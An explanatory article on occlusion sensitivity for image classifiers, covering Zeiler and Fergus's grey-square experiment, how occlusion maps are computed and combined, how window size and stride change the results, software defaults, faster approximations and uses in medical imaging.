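# Occlusion sensitivity: explaining a classifier by hiding parts of its input

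## What is occlusion sensitivity, and what was it invented to show?

Occlusion sensitivity is a method for finding which parts of an input mattered to one prediction of a trained machine-learning model. The user hides part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changed, then repeats this at other positions until every part has been hidden. The resulting grid of scores, called an occlusion map, is usually shown as a heatmap over the original picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* for neural networks that recognise images, using a grey square to hide parts of the image. Researchers still use it widely, especially in medical imaging.

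### Classifiers and their outputs

Most of the models concerned are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as breeds of dog. It first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last step converts the logits into class probabilities between 0 and 1, usually by one of two functions. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials for all K classes:

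p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because these probabilities must sum to one, lowering the second logit from 1 to −1 raises the first class's probability to 0.84, even though its own logit hasn't changed. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), calculates each class's probability from its own logit alone. It turns the original three logits into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which need not sum to one. This suits inputs where several classes can be present at once, such as a recording of two bird species.

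A class probability comes with no reasons attached. Post-hoc attribution is the general name for methods that try to supply some: they take a model after its training is over and give each part of one input a score for how much that part affected one prediction. Occlusion sensitivity is about the simplest of them. Cover a region R of the input x, run the model f again, and take the fall in its output as the score of that region:

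score(R) = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, give essentially this formula and credit the idea to Zeiler and Fergus. The formula doesn't specify whether the output f is a logit or a probability, or what replaces R (the fill, such as grey, zeros or a blur), and both choices change the map.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.80 for "Pomeranian". If covering the dog's face lowers that to 0.30, the face scores +0.50, and the model was using something there as evidence for the class. If covering a ball beside the dog raises the probability to 0.88, the ball scores −0.08, which means it had been counting against "Pomeranian", perhaps by supporting a rival class. A score near zero means only that this particular replacement made little difference. The covered region may still contain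 evidence for the class if a second region carries the same evidence.

### The model and the world

A large positive score is evidence that the model uses something in the region. Because every term in the formula concerns the model, the score does not show whether the region has any real connection with what the model predicts. These two questions are easy to confuse in medicine.

*Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Jovovic, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to tell people with bowel cancer from people without it, using only photographs of the back of the eye. Its AUROC was 0.945, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The occlusion maps had the biggest drops in the central retina, but this does not show that bowel cancer leaves its mark there. The study did not separate patients by treatment, so the classifier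 may have picked up effects of chemotherapy. The central region's share of the total score was also almost the same in people with cancer (52.1%) as in people without (50.9%). The researchers read the maps as a sign that the classifier was not relying on uneven lighting at the edges of the photographs, and they state that attribution cannot establish causes or biological mechanisms.

Pathologists have begun to use separate words for the two questions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of explanation methods for tissue images, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) use "causal validity" for whether changing a region changes the model's prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation makes sense given medical knowledge. A heatmap that highlights the edge of a microscope slide has low causability, but it may still describe a bad model accurately,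 in which case it is useful.

### The grey square experiment

Zeiler and Fergus were working just after convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over an image, had transformed image recognition. One such network won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody had a good account of why these networks worked, and one suspicion was that they might get the right answer for the wrong reason. If most photographs of a dog breed show the dog on a lawn, for example, a network can score well by recognising lawns. So Zeiler and Fergus asked whether the model was responding to the object or just to its surroundings.

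They trained their eight-layer network, which had a softmax output, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They then moved a grey square over each of three test images and recorded three things at every position.

The first was the activity in one feature map, the grid of responses that one learned filter produces across the image. Of the maps in the fifth layer, which is the last convolutional layer, they picked the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture and summed its activity over all locations. The second was the probability of the correct class, and the third was the most probable class. The probability plot showed the probability itself, so low values marked the important places. Later work usually plots the drop, as in the formula above, so high values mark them. Since f(x) is the same at every position, the two plots contain the same information.

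In the picture of a Pomeranian, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, activity in that map fell and so did the probability of "Pomeranian". "Pomeranian" remained the most probable class for most positions of the square. But the picture also contained a ball, and when the square hid the face and left the ball in view, the most probable class became "tennis ball". This suggests that the network had detected both objects and that seeing the face made it rank "Pomeranian" first.

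In the second picture, whose correct label was "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third, which showed an Afghan hound among several other objects, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classifier depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus's explanation is that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the most active one need not decide the answer. The prediction was also least stable for the third picture. The key to its plot of most probable classes lists ten labels, including "Gordon setter", "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly".

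The experiment was also a check on another explanation method, the deconvolutional network, though later accounts tend to omit this. Most of the paper is about this method, which projects a feature map's activity back into a picture of whatever caused it. Such pictures look persuasive, but a sceptic could doubt that they show what really activated the feature map. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the projection, the feature map's activity fell sharply, which they took as validation of their other projections too.

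### What three pictures can establish

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their three examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". In the discussion that closes the 2014 conference version, they were more careful, writing that the model is highly sensitive to local structure and "is not just using broad scene context". The evidence supports the more careful claim. Three examples are enough to refute the claim that the network only ever uses the background, but they don't show how often it does. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, and Zeiler and Fergus don't report a count over any larger sample, how they chose the three examples, or the size of the square.

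Even within the three pictures, a large drop when the object is covered does not mean that the surroundings contributed nothing. One of the paper's projections shows a fifth-layer feature map that responds to grass in the background and not to the objects in front. The network had therefore learned to detect grass, and the occlusion examples don't show how much that detector affected its classification of other photographs.

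The 2013 version contains a further masking experiment that the conference version omits. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of each face, for instance the left eye. For each dog they computed how the network's internal features changed, then counted how often the direction of change differed between pairs of dogs. A low figure means that hiding that part alters the representation in much the same way in each dog. At the fifth layer the figures were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random patches. At the seventh layer the gap had nearly disappeared, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random patches. Five dogs is again a tiny sample, but the random patches served as a control, which the three pictures lacked.

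Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko had already published a more general form of the idea in 2008, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, which Zeiler and Fergus do not cite. They compared a model's prediction for a case with the prediction it would make if one attribute were unknown. For a loan application, this could mean measuring how the predicted risk of default changes when the applicant's income is unknown. Seen this way, a grey square is a rough attempt to make part of a photograph unknown to the network, and how well it works depends on how the network responds to grey squares.

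### The contrast with gradient maps

The main alternative appeared within weeks, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It scores each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that pixel, which measures how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed very slightly. For a colour image, the score is the largest value across the three channels. This method computes the whole map in one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, whereas occlusion needs a new run of the model for each position of the window.

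A gradient measures how the score responds to an infinitesimal change in the input, while occlusion measures the effect of a large change. If the score equals the amount of evidence a, capped at 1, and a = 3, then a slight change in a does not affect the score, so the gradient is zero. Replacing a with zero, as occlusion would, lowers the score from 1 to 0. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls this failure saturation and explains that once a unit in the network has reached its limit, a gradient map can show important inputs as unimportant.

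Occlusion avoids that trap. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that methods of this kind directly estimate a feature's marginal effect, meaning the difference it makes when everything else stays in place. They add that the result depends heavily on how many features one removes together. A gradient map has no window size to choose, but it requires a differentiable model and access to its internals. Occlusion requires only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so it works equally well on a decision tree or on a commercial product whose network is secret.

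### Where researchers use it now

That last property explains much of why the method is still used. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies and found that occlusion sensitivity was among the most common post-hoc methods. They note that methods of this type may be the only option for proprietary models, but warn that a method's popularity doesn't show that it is reliable. Other fields rely more on gradients. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers 61 reports, in which 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method were Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from gradients at a late layer of the network.

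Many researchers now ask Zeiler and Fergus's question about classifiers that detect disease. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* moves grey patches over photographs of skin and finds the largest drops inside the lesions. The peak drop was about 0.6 for vascular lesions but only about 0.015 for dermatofibromas, a benign growth. The paper attributes the low figure to subtle visual features. That may be right, but such a small drop is weak evidence of which part of the image the model relied on. For brain scans, *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* replaces the square patch with a small cube and averages the maps of 100 people.

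Occlusion sensitivity can also be applied to inputs other than photographs. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) blanks out short stretches of the brain-wave recordings given to a model that detects depression. *Enhanced tactile coding in rat neocortex under darkness* hides one of 32 recording channels from a rat's brain. *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of DNA Minicircles Through Atomic Force Microscopy* uses the method to locate the parts of a microscope image that separate circular DNA molecules from teardrops, rods and figures of eight. Researchers occasionally study the heatmaps themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows people occlusion heatmaps alongside a model's answers to visual puzzles to test how far they rely on its advice.

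Some later studies offer no stronger evidence than papers did in 2013. *Automated Classification of Endometrial Pathologies Using Artificial Intelligence* includes an occlusion map for a single image, a correctly classified fibroid, and describes it only as a "qualitative indication" of what influenced the model. Of the 61 studies in the dental review, 56 checked whether their explanations fell in a plausible place, but none tested whether those explanations were faithful to the model.

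## How is an occlusion map computed, step by step?

The procedure is a loop around a trained model, short enough to write in a few lines of code. For a square window on an image it goes like this:

1. Choose the class to explain and the output to read for it, either the logit or the class probability. Choose the window size w, the stride s (the distance the window moves between two measurements) and the fill.
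2. Run the model on the intact image and keep the output, f(x).
3. Copy the image, place the window in the top left corner of the copy and write the fill over everything inside it.
4. Run the model on the copy, subtract its output from f(x), and store the difference with the window's position.
5. Move the window s pixels to the right and repeat steps 3 and 4 on a fresh copy. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge, move down s pixels and carry on until the window has crossed the whole image.
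6. Turn the stored differences into a map the size of the image.

Step 5 uses a fresh copy so that only one region is missing at a time. The class in step 1 is usually the model's top prediction, but it can be any class. Each run returns an output for every class, so one pass of the window can produce a map for each class. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion*, a tutorial for the MATLAB programming environment, compares three classes for a photograph of a poodle–spaniel cross. The network gave "miniature poodle" a probability of 0.23, "toy poodle" 0.17 and "Tibetan terrier" 0.11. In the maps, the dog's back counted towards both poodle classes, and its mouth and ears counted towards the terrier class.

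After step 5, we have a difference for each window, but a heatmap needs a value for each pixel. There is more than one way to compute the pixel values from the window differences.

### Turning the differences into a map

One way to build the map is to record each difference at the centre of its window. This gives a small grid with one cell per window position, which the software then enlarges to the size of the image. Another way is to assign each difference to every pixel under its window and, where windows overlap, average the differences at each pixel. Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, takes the average.

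For example, a window of four pixels with a stride of two fits in three places on a strip of eight pixels, over pixels 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8. Suppose the output falls by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 at these positions. The table shows three maps of those measurements, the last made by adding the differences instead of averaging them.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
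| Recorded at the centre, then enlarged | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Averaged over covering windows | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Summed over covering windows | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The enlarged grid peaks at pixels 4 and 5 with a value of 0.60, which is how much the output fell when the window covered pixels 3 to 6. The averaged map peaks at pixels 5 and 6 with only 0.40. Neither map is wrong, because three measurements are too few to determine how the 0.60 divides among four pixels, and each rule has to spread it somehow. Averaging spreads it more widely as the overlap grows, which blurs the map.

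Enlarging the grid can also shift values towards the border. The centre of a window that stays inside the image is always at least half the window's width from the border. On an image 224 pixels wide, with w = 32 and s = 16, the 13 centres in a row run from pixel 16 to pixel 208. If the software stretches the 13 cells over all 224 pixels, the middle of the first cell is at about pixel 9, some 7 pixels from where the measurement was made. The error falls to zero at the centre of the image.

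Summing is the riskiest of the three because more windows cover the middle of an image than its edges. If the output fell by 0.3 at every position in the strip above, averaging would give a flat 0.3, while summing would give 0.3 at the ends and 0.6 in the middle. With a 32-pixel window and a stride of 1, one window covers the corner pixel of a photograph and 1,024 cover a pixel well inside it. The formula in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) has this problem because it adds the scores of all the windows that cover a pixel, then divides the whole map by its total. The paper's own tests of ordinary occlusion used Captum, so the problem doesn't affect them.

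Their formula also replaces the plain difference with a relative one:

score(R) = 1 − p(masked) / p(intact)

Here p(intact) is the class probability for the whole image, and p(masked) is the probability with region R hidden. Because the score divides the drop by p(intact), a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 both score 0.5, where plain subtraction would give 0.40 and 0.05. Within one map, this division changes only the scale, because p(intact) is the same at every position, but it matters when comparing maps of different images or classes. Dividing the whole map by its total afterwards removes the scale, so a map whose largest drop was 0.6 can look the same as one whose largest drop was 0.015. Switching between logits and probabilities is a bigger change, since a softmax probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

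### The number of runs

Along an axis of N pixels, the window starts at 0, s, 2s and so on. After k moves its far edge is at ks + w, which must not exceed N. The largest possible k is therefore (N − w)/s rounded down, and the starting position adds one:

positions per axis = floor((N − w)/s) + 1

The number of runs for a square image is the square of this number, plus one for the intact image. With N = 224 and w = 32, the window has 49 positions at a stride of 32, 169 at 16, 625 at 8 and 37,249 at 1. Halving a small stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, or multiplies it by nearly eight for a three-dimensional scan. A cube 16 voxels a side moving through a volume 128 voxels a side has 512 positions at a stride of 16, 3,375 at 8 and 1,442,897 at 1.

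If s doesn't divide N − w, the formula leaves a strip uncovered. At a stride of 20, the 32-pixel window has ten positions per axis and stops at pixel 212, so the last 12 pixels are never hidden and get no score. The software can leave them out, or add a final window that is either cut short or moved back to end at the border. Captum rounds up instead of down, which adds an eleventh window 24 pixels wide.

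The formula for the number of positions varies between papers. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) gives floor((N − w + 1)/s) per axis. This agrees with the formula above when s = 1, but at a stride of 16 it gives 12 positions instead of 13 and leaves out the last 16 pixels.

### Doing the same work faster

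The runs do not depend on one another, so a computer can process many altered copies together in a batch. Batching leaves the map unchanged but uses more memory, and the speedup is limited because the model still has to do all the arithmetic for every copy. Nakandala and colleagues found that batching alone made the computation less than twice as fast. They cite an earlier experiment with a more elaborate form of occlusion that needed 500,000 runs for a single image and took an hour on a graphics processor (GPU).

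Their own tool, Krypton, reuses computation because the copies are nearly identical. Each filter in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, so hiding a window changes only the responses near that window. Krypton runs the intact image once and stores every layer's output. For each window position, it recomputes the affected patch and uses the stored values for everything else. The patch grows as it passes through the network. For example, a filter three pixels wide, moving one pixel at a time, turns a change 16 pixels wide into one 18 pixels wide, and the next such layer widens it to 20. Fully connected layers, which usually come at the end, combine values from all locations, so Krypton recomputes them in full.

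The result is the same map as before. For VGG16, a network with small filters, Krypton computed the map 5.4 times as fast as batching on a CPU and 3.9 times as fast on a GPU, using a 16-pixel window and a stride of 4. For Inception3, whose branching structure makes reuse harder, it was only 0.7 times as fast on a GPU. The speedup depends on changes staying local. In a vision transformer, each part of the image can affect every other part from the first attention layer onwards, so there is little to reuse.

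Krypton can go faster still if the user accepts an approximate map. One shortcut stops the recomputed patch from growing beyond a set share of the layer. Another scans the image with a large stride S₁, picks out the fraction r of the image with the biggest drops, and rescans only that part with the small stride S₂. The gain in speed from the two-stage scan is

S₁² / (S₂² + r·S₁²)

or 3.2 times for S₁ = 16, S₂ = 4 and r = 0.25. With both shortcuts, the best result was 34.5 times the speed of batching, on retinal scans. Nakandala and colleagues had set r to 0.1 there because they expected the diseased area to be small. That is a reasonable guess for a retina, but it builds an assumption about where the evidence lies into a method meant to find out. If the coarse scan misses a region, the fine scan never visits it. A journal version, *Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating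 Deep CNN Inference* (2020), extends the reuse of stored results to recognising objects in video.

A more drastic saving appears in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022), which avoids the repeated runs by using the gradient. If the change to the input is small, a first-order Taylor expansion predicts the new output:

f(x with R replaced) ≈ f(x) + Σ (fill_i − x_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

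The sum runs over the pixels i in the region. One forward and one backward pass give every derivative, and each window position then needs only multiplication and addition. The paper justifies this approximation by noting that the hidden region is typically small. But hiding a small region can still change its pixel values a lot, and the approximation then has the same weakness as gradient maps, predicting no drop where the model's response has saturated.

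### What four programs compute

Captum leaves most of the choices to the user. Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, sets more of them, according to its documentation page, *Occlusion sensitivity*. The other two programs in the table are MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, and the MATLAB function described in MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*.

| | Output scored | Default window | Default stride | Default fill | Edges | Combination |
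|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Whatever the supplied function returns | None; the user must choose | 1 | 0 | Cuts the last window short | Average over covering windows |
| Xplique | Logit in the formula; in practice, whatever the model returns | 3 | 3 | 0 | Not documented | Not documented |
| MONAI | Probability with the region hidden, not a difference | 16 | 12 at an overlap of 0.25, 6 at 0.6 | A smooth fade, reaching zero at the window's centre | Full-size windows | Average that gives window centres more weight |
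| MathWorks (MATLAB) | Softmax probability, for classifiers | 20% of the image | 10% of the image | Mean of each colour channel | Clips windows at the border, or leaves out those that would cross it | One value per window, enlarged by smooth interpolation |

Some of these entries are easy to misread. Captum and Xplique use whatever number the model outputs. Many PyTorch classifiers output logits and leave the softmax to other code, so two people can apply the same function to the same network and get maps of different quantities if only one of them includes the softmax in the model. Captum also counts colour as a dimension of the window. A window of 3 × 32 × 32 hides a square in all three colour channels at once, whereas 1 × 32 × 32 hides it in one channel at a time, which takes three times as many runs and measures each channel's effect separately.

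MONAI applies the softmax or sigmoid itself, selecting between them by the number of channels in the input image. A greyscale scan has one channel and gets the sigmoid, even if the classes are mutually exclusive diseases, so their probabilities may not sum to one. If the model already ends in a softmax, MONAI by default applies a second function on top of it, but the user can turn this off.

MONAI also sets the stride indirectly, from the overlap between windows, which the user gives as a fraction. It multiplies the window size by one minus that fraction and rounds down. With an overlap of 0.25, a 16-pixel window has a stride of 12 pixels. Along each axis, the middle 8 pixels of a typical window then aren't covered by any other window, so the map consists of squares of uniform value joined by narrow blended strips. A MONAI contributor, kavin2003 (2025), reported that this setting produced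 "severe grid artifacts" that made most maps unusable, and showed a map with an overlap of 0.6 for comparison. The project merged the contributor's change to the default overlap in May 2025.

MATLAB's occlusion maps can look more detailed than they are. For a 224-pixel image, the default window is 45 pixels wide and the default stride is 22. If the windows all stay inside the image, that makes 9 positions per axis, or 81 measurements. Bicubic interpolation turns these into a smooth map of 50,176 pixels. It can also overshoot, so the map's highest value may be slightly above the largest drop in score the program measured.

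### The settings are part of the result

Reproducing an occlusion map requires the model, the image, the class, the output scored, the window, the stride, the fill, the treatment of edges and the combination rule. The same model and image can give different maps if the other settings change. On a 224-pixel image, Xplique's defaults hide 3-pixel squares at about 5,500 positions, while MATLAB's hide 45-pixel squares at about 81.

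Window size and stride can also change which parts of an image appear important. In MathWorks' *compare deep learning visualization methods*, the default map of a dog highlights its ear and eye. With a 15-pixel window and a stride of 10, the map highlights the ear and fur on the dog's back. The example changes both settings at once, so it can't show which one caused the difference.

The software's name doesn't fully specify how a map was computed, because defaults change between versions. The version MONAI (2020) published subtracted the output for the hidden image from the output for the intact one, so high values marked important regions. It filled the window with zeros. Its documentation described the default window as a cube of 5 voxels a side, but the code hid only 4 a side because it left out the last voxel of the range. A later version used a 15-voxel window, a stride of 1 and the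 image's mean as the fill. It returned the output with the region hidden, without subtracting, so low values marked the important regions. Anyone who compared maps from the two versions without noticing this change would have read one of them backwards.

The settings used in published experiments can be just as hard to determine. Valois and colleagues state in their main text that ordinary occlusion used the same 64-pixel window size as their own method, but in their appendix they give a window size of 32 pixels, a stride of 1 and approximately 9,216 windows. On their 224-pixel images, the appendix settings would need 37,249 windows. A stride of 2 would need 9,409, which is much closer to the number they report.

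## How does the window size change the map?

If the window is much smaller than an object, the classifier may still recognise the object from the part left visible, in which case the map stays blank. If the window is much larger than the object, the output falls even when the window covers only the object's edge, so the map marks an area bigger than the object. A simple one-dimensional model shows when each happens.

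### An object on a line

Suppose an object takes up L neighbouring pixels on a long strip. A classifier outputs 0 if the window hides at least h of those pixels, and 1 if it detects the object. The window is w pixels long and moves one pixel at a time, and the map records each drop in output at the window's centre.

If w is smaller than h, no position hides enough and the map is blank. Otherwise the map marks an unbroken stretch of window centres:

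marked length = L + w − 2h + 1

If any overlap stops the detection, then h = 1 and the marked length is L + w − 1, always at least as long as the object. If the window has to cover the whole object, then h = L. In that case every window shorter than the object gives a blank map, and longer ones mark w − L + 1 pixels. For an object of 20 pixels, the formula gives these marked lengths:

| Pixels that must be hidden (h) | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 20 | w = 40 |
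|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any overlap) | 24 | 29 | 39 | 59 |
| 10 (half the object) | blank | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| 20 (the whole object) | blank | blank | 1 | 21 |

The marked length equals the object's true length only when w = 2h − 1, where w is the window's width and h is how many pixels of the object's length must be hidden before the model's score drops. The best window therefore depends on both the object's size and how much of it the model needs to see, and the user knows neither in advance. A 40-pixel window can nearly triple the object's apparent length or show it almost exactly.

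Averaging over all the windows that cover a pixel, as Captum does, spreads the marks further. With h = 1, the nonzero stretch is L + 2w − 2 pixels long, or 98 pixels for the 20-pixel object and the 40-pixel window, although the values fade towards the ends.

### Tennis balls and photographs

In *SAM*, a study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested different window sizes on two images of a tennis ball against an empty background. Both images were 224 pixels wide, but the ball was 19 pixels across in one and 84 in the other. They slid windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels over each image.

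For the small ball, the marked square grew with the window until it was larger than the ball. If any overlap were enough to mark a position, the strip model would predict a width of 23 pixels for the smallest window and 71 for the largest. For the large ball, the maps were blank with windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. The ball showed up with windows of 41 and 53 pixels, though neither could cover it. The large ball is 84 pixels across and has an area of about 5,540 pixels. A 29-pixel window hides at most 15% of that area and a 41-pixel window hides at most 30%, so the classifier seems to have needed more than about 70% of the ball to stay confident.

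By this measure, Xplique's default window of 3 pixels would almost certainly miss the large ball, while MATLAB's default of 45 pixels would find it.

Bansal and colleagues then used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. The stride was always 3. They compared the map from a 29-pixel window with the maps from the other four sizes, and separately compared the map from a 53-pixel window with those from 52- and 54-pixel windows. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, and computed a localization error, which is lower when the map picks out the labelled object more accurately.

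| Network | SSIM, 29 px against 5, 17, 41 and 53 px | SSIM, 53 px against 52 and 54 px | Mean localization error, 52–54 px | Spread of that error (standard deviation) | Spread as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 26% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 25% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 18% |

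A one-pixel change in window size therefore left the maps nearly the same but noticeably changed the localization error. Bansal and colleagues write that the spread in this error was about 10% of its mean, but their table gives 12% to 26%. The 10% looks more like the absolute spread, not divided by the mean, for the two ordinary networks. Over the full range of window sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels, the spread was 52% to 68% of the mean.

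The scoring method may explain why nearly identical maps get different scores. ImageNet localization usually counts as a success only if a box drawn around the strongest part of the map overlaps the true box by at least half. If the error here is measured the same way, a slight change in the map can turn a success into a failure. The one-pixel test covered only windows of about 53 pixels. The maps might change more with a 5-pixel window, where one pixel is a fifth of the width.

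Some of the difference between the maps from large and small windows comes from how Bansal and colleagues drew them. They stretched each grid of measurements over the whole image, which distorts the map more when the window is large. At a stride of 3, the stretching widens everything by about 1% for a 5-pixel window and by 29% for a 53-pixel one. This adds to the exaggeration of small objects that large windows already cause.

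The robust networks' maps were no more consistent than the ordinary networks' maps when the window size changed a lot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that training against small changes to individual pixels doesn't prepare a network for losing a whole patch.

Even a 53-pixel window was too small for some photographs. A picture of a white fence gave a nearly blank map at every window size, although the network had classified it correctly. So a blank or faint map may mean only that the window was too small. That may also be why the skin study described earlier found such a small drop on dermatofibromas.

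### Choosing a size by eye

Several papers show maps of one image at different window sizes and pick the size that looks best. *Grad-CAM* compares windows of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels for the class "tiger cat" and favors 35. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) favors 10. Both papers describe their choice as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. Their procedures differ, since Zintgraf and colleagues fill the window with pixels sampled from a statistical model and score the change in log-odds. Neither paper tests which size gives the most faithful map.

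*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* makes a similar comparison with grey squares in its opening figure. Only the larger squares produce maps that focus on the main subject. Calling the larger squares better for that reason would assume that the network relies on the main subject, which is what the map is supposed to test. If a network recognises a dog breed mainly by the lawn, someone who adjusts the window until the map settles on the dog will miss that the network has learned the wrong thing.

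A one-pixel window, the smallest possible, produces a different kind of map. Zintgraf and colleagues hid single pixels in a photograph of an elephant and were surprised that this changed AlexNet's output at all. The 5% of pixels with the largest effects traced the outlines of objects, whereas a gradient map concentrated on the objects themselves. But the researchers found it hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it, and they recommend larger windows for that purpose.

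A map of single pixels may show outlines partly because of how the hidden pixels are filled in. The statistical model predicts a hidden pixel from its neighbours. In the middle of a smooth grey flank, it will usually predict nearly the same grey, so the image and the classifier's output barely change. At an edge the prediction is more likely to be wrong, so the fill tends to change the image more. Zintgraf and colleagues accept this as part of the method, since they want pixels to count as relevant only if their neighbours don't predict them well.

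Computing time affects the choice too. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a comparison of network maps with human gaze, notes that researchers commonly hide patches of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels instead of single pixels, depending on the resolution they need and the computing power they have. On a 224-pixel image, hiding 10-pixel squares laid side by side takes 484 runs instead of 50,176, though almost all of this reduction comes from the larger stride.

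### Why a large-window map is not an average of small-window maps

One might hope to avoid the choice by making a single map with a very small window and blurring it to get the others. This would work if the model simply added up contributions from separate pixels:

f(x) = b + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_N(x_N)

Here b is a constant and each g depends on one pixel alone. Hiding a window would then lower the output by the sum of the drops from hiding each of its pixels alone, provided the fill were the same. Every large-window map would be a moving sum of the single-pixel map, or a moving average if divided by the number of pixels in the window.

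Neural networks don't add up pixels this way. In the strip model with h = 10, hiding any single pixel of the object has no effect, so the single-pixel map and any average of it are zero everywhere. Yet a 10-pixel window over the object causes a drop of 1. With h = 1, the sum is too large. Hiding any one of the object's pixels causes a drop of 1, so the sum for a 10-pixel window is 10, but the true drop is still 1. Interactions between regions can make the combined effect larger or smaller than the sum, and a single-pixel map can't show which.

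Blurring or sharpening the map from one window size doesn't produce the map from another, because each size tests whether the model can do without a different amount of the image at each location. In their recommendations for pathology, Innani and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test several sizes and check whether the result is stable. They warn that a large mask may remove several features at once, while a small one can amplify noise.

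### Using several sizes

The most direct remedy is to run the whole procedure at several sizes. In the strip model, a sweep can even recover the object's length. The smallest window that causes any drop has w = h, and the marked length at any larger size then gives

L = marked length − w + 2h − 1

If the output first drops with a 10-pixel window, and a 40-pixel window marks 41 pixels, the object is 20 pixels long. The calculation won't be exact on a real image, because outputs fall gradually and photographs contain more than one piece of evidence. But the window size at which hiding a region first lowers the output is still useful to know, and a single map doesn't show it.

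Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, averaged maps from three window sizes to explain networks that predict how authentic people will find AI-generated images. They hid squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide at a stride of 1, which took about two hours per image for an ensemble of 60 models. On a 224-pixel image, the three sizes together have 118,148 window positions, which helps explain the time. A larger stride would have made the process much faster.

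Averaging the maps also hides how scores change with window size, which is much of the reason for running a sweep. A region that scores zero at 3 and 17 pixels and high at 65 can get the same average as a region that scores moderately at every size. Large windows tend to cause larger drops, so they can dominate the average unless the maps are rescaled first. Showing the maps side by side on one colour scale avoids both problems but gives the reader more to look at.

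### Windows that follow shapes

A square window usually covers part of an object and part of its surroundings, so researchers have tried hiding regions that follow the image's own boundaries. A common choice is superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, point out that superpixels can split one structure or merge several. Their method divides the image into nested light and dark shapes and replaces hidden shapes with mid-grey. They argue that changing the kind of region hidden changes the explanation itself, so it should be chosen as carefully as the attribution method.

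MorphoSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other hidden regions. It isn't occlusion in the strict sense, because it never scores a region by hiding that region alone. But the paper usefully compares rectangular regions with regions that follow boundaries, by running ShapBPT, an existing method of the same family, with each. It scores the maps in two ways. Deletion hides the regions in order of importance and tracks how fast the class probability falls, so a lower score is better. Insertion reveals them in the same order, so a higher score is better.

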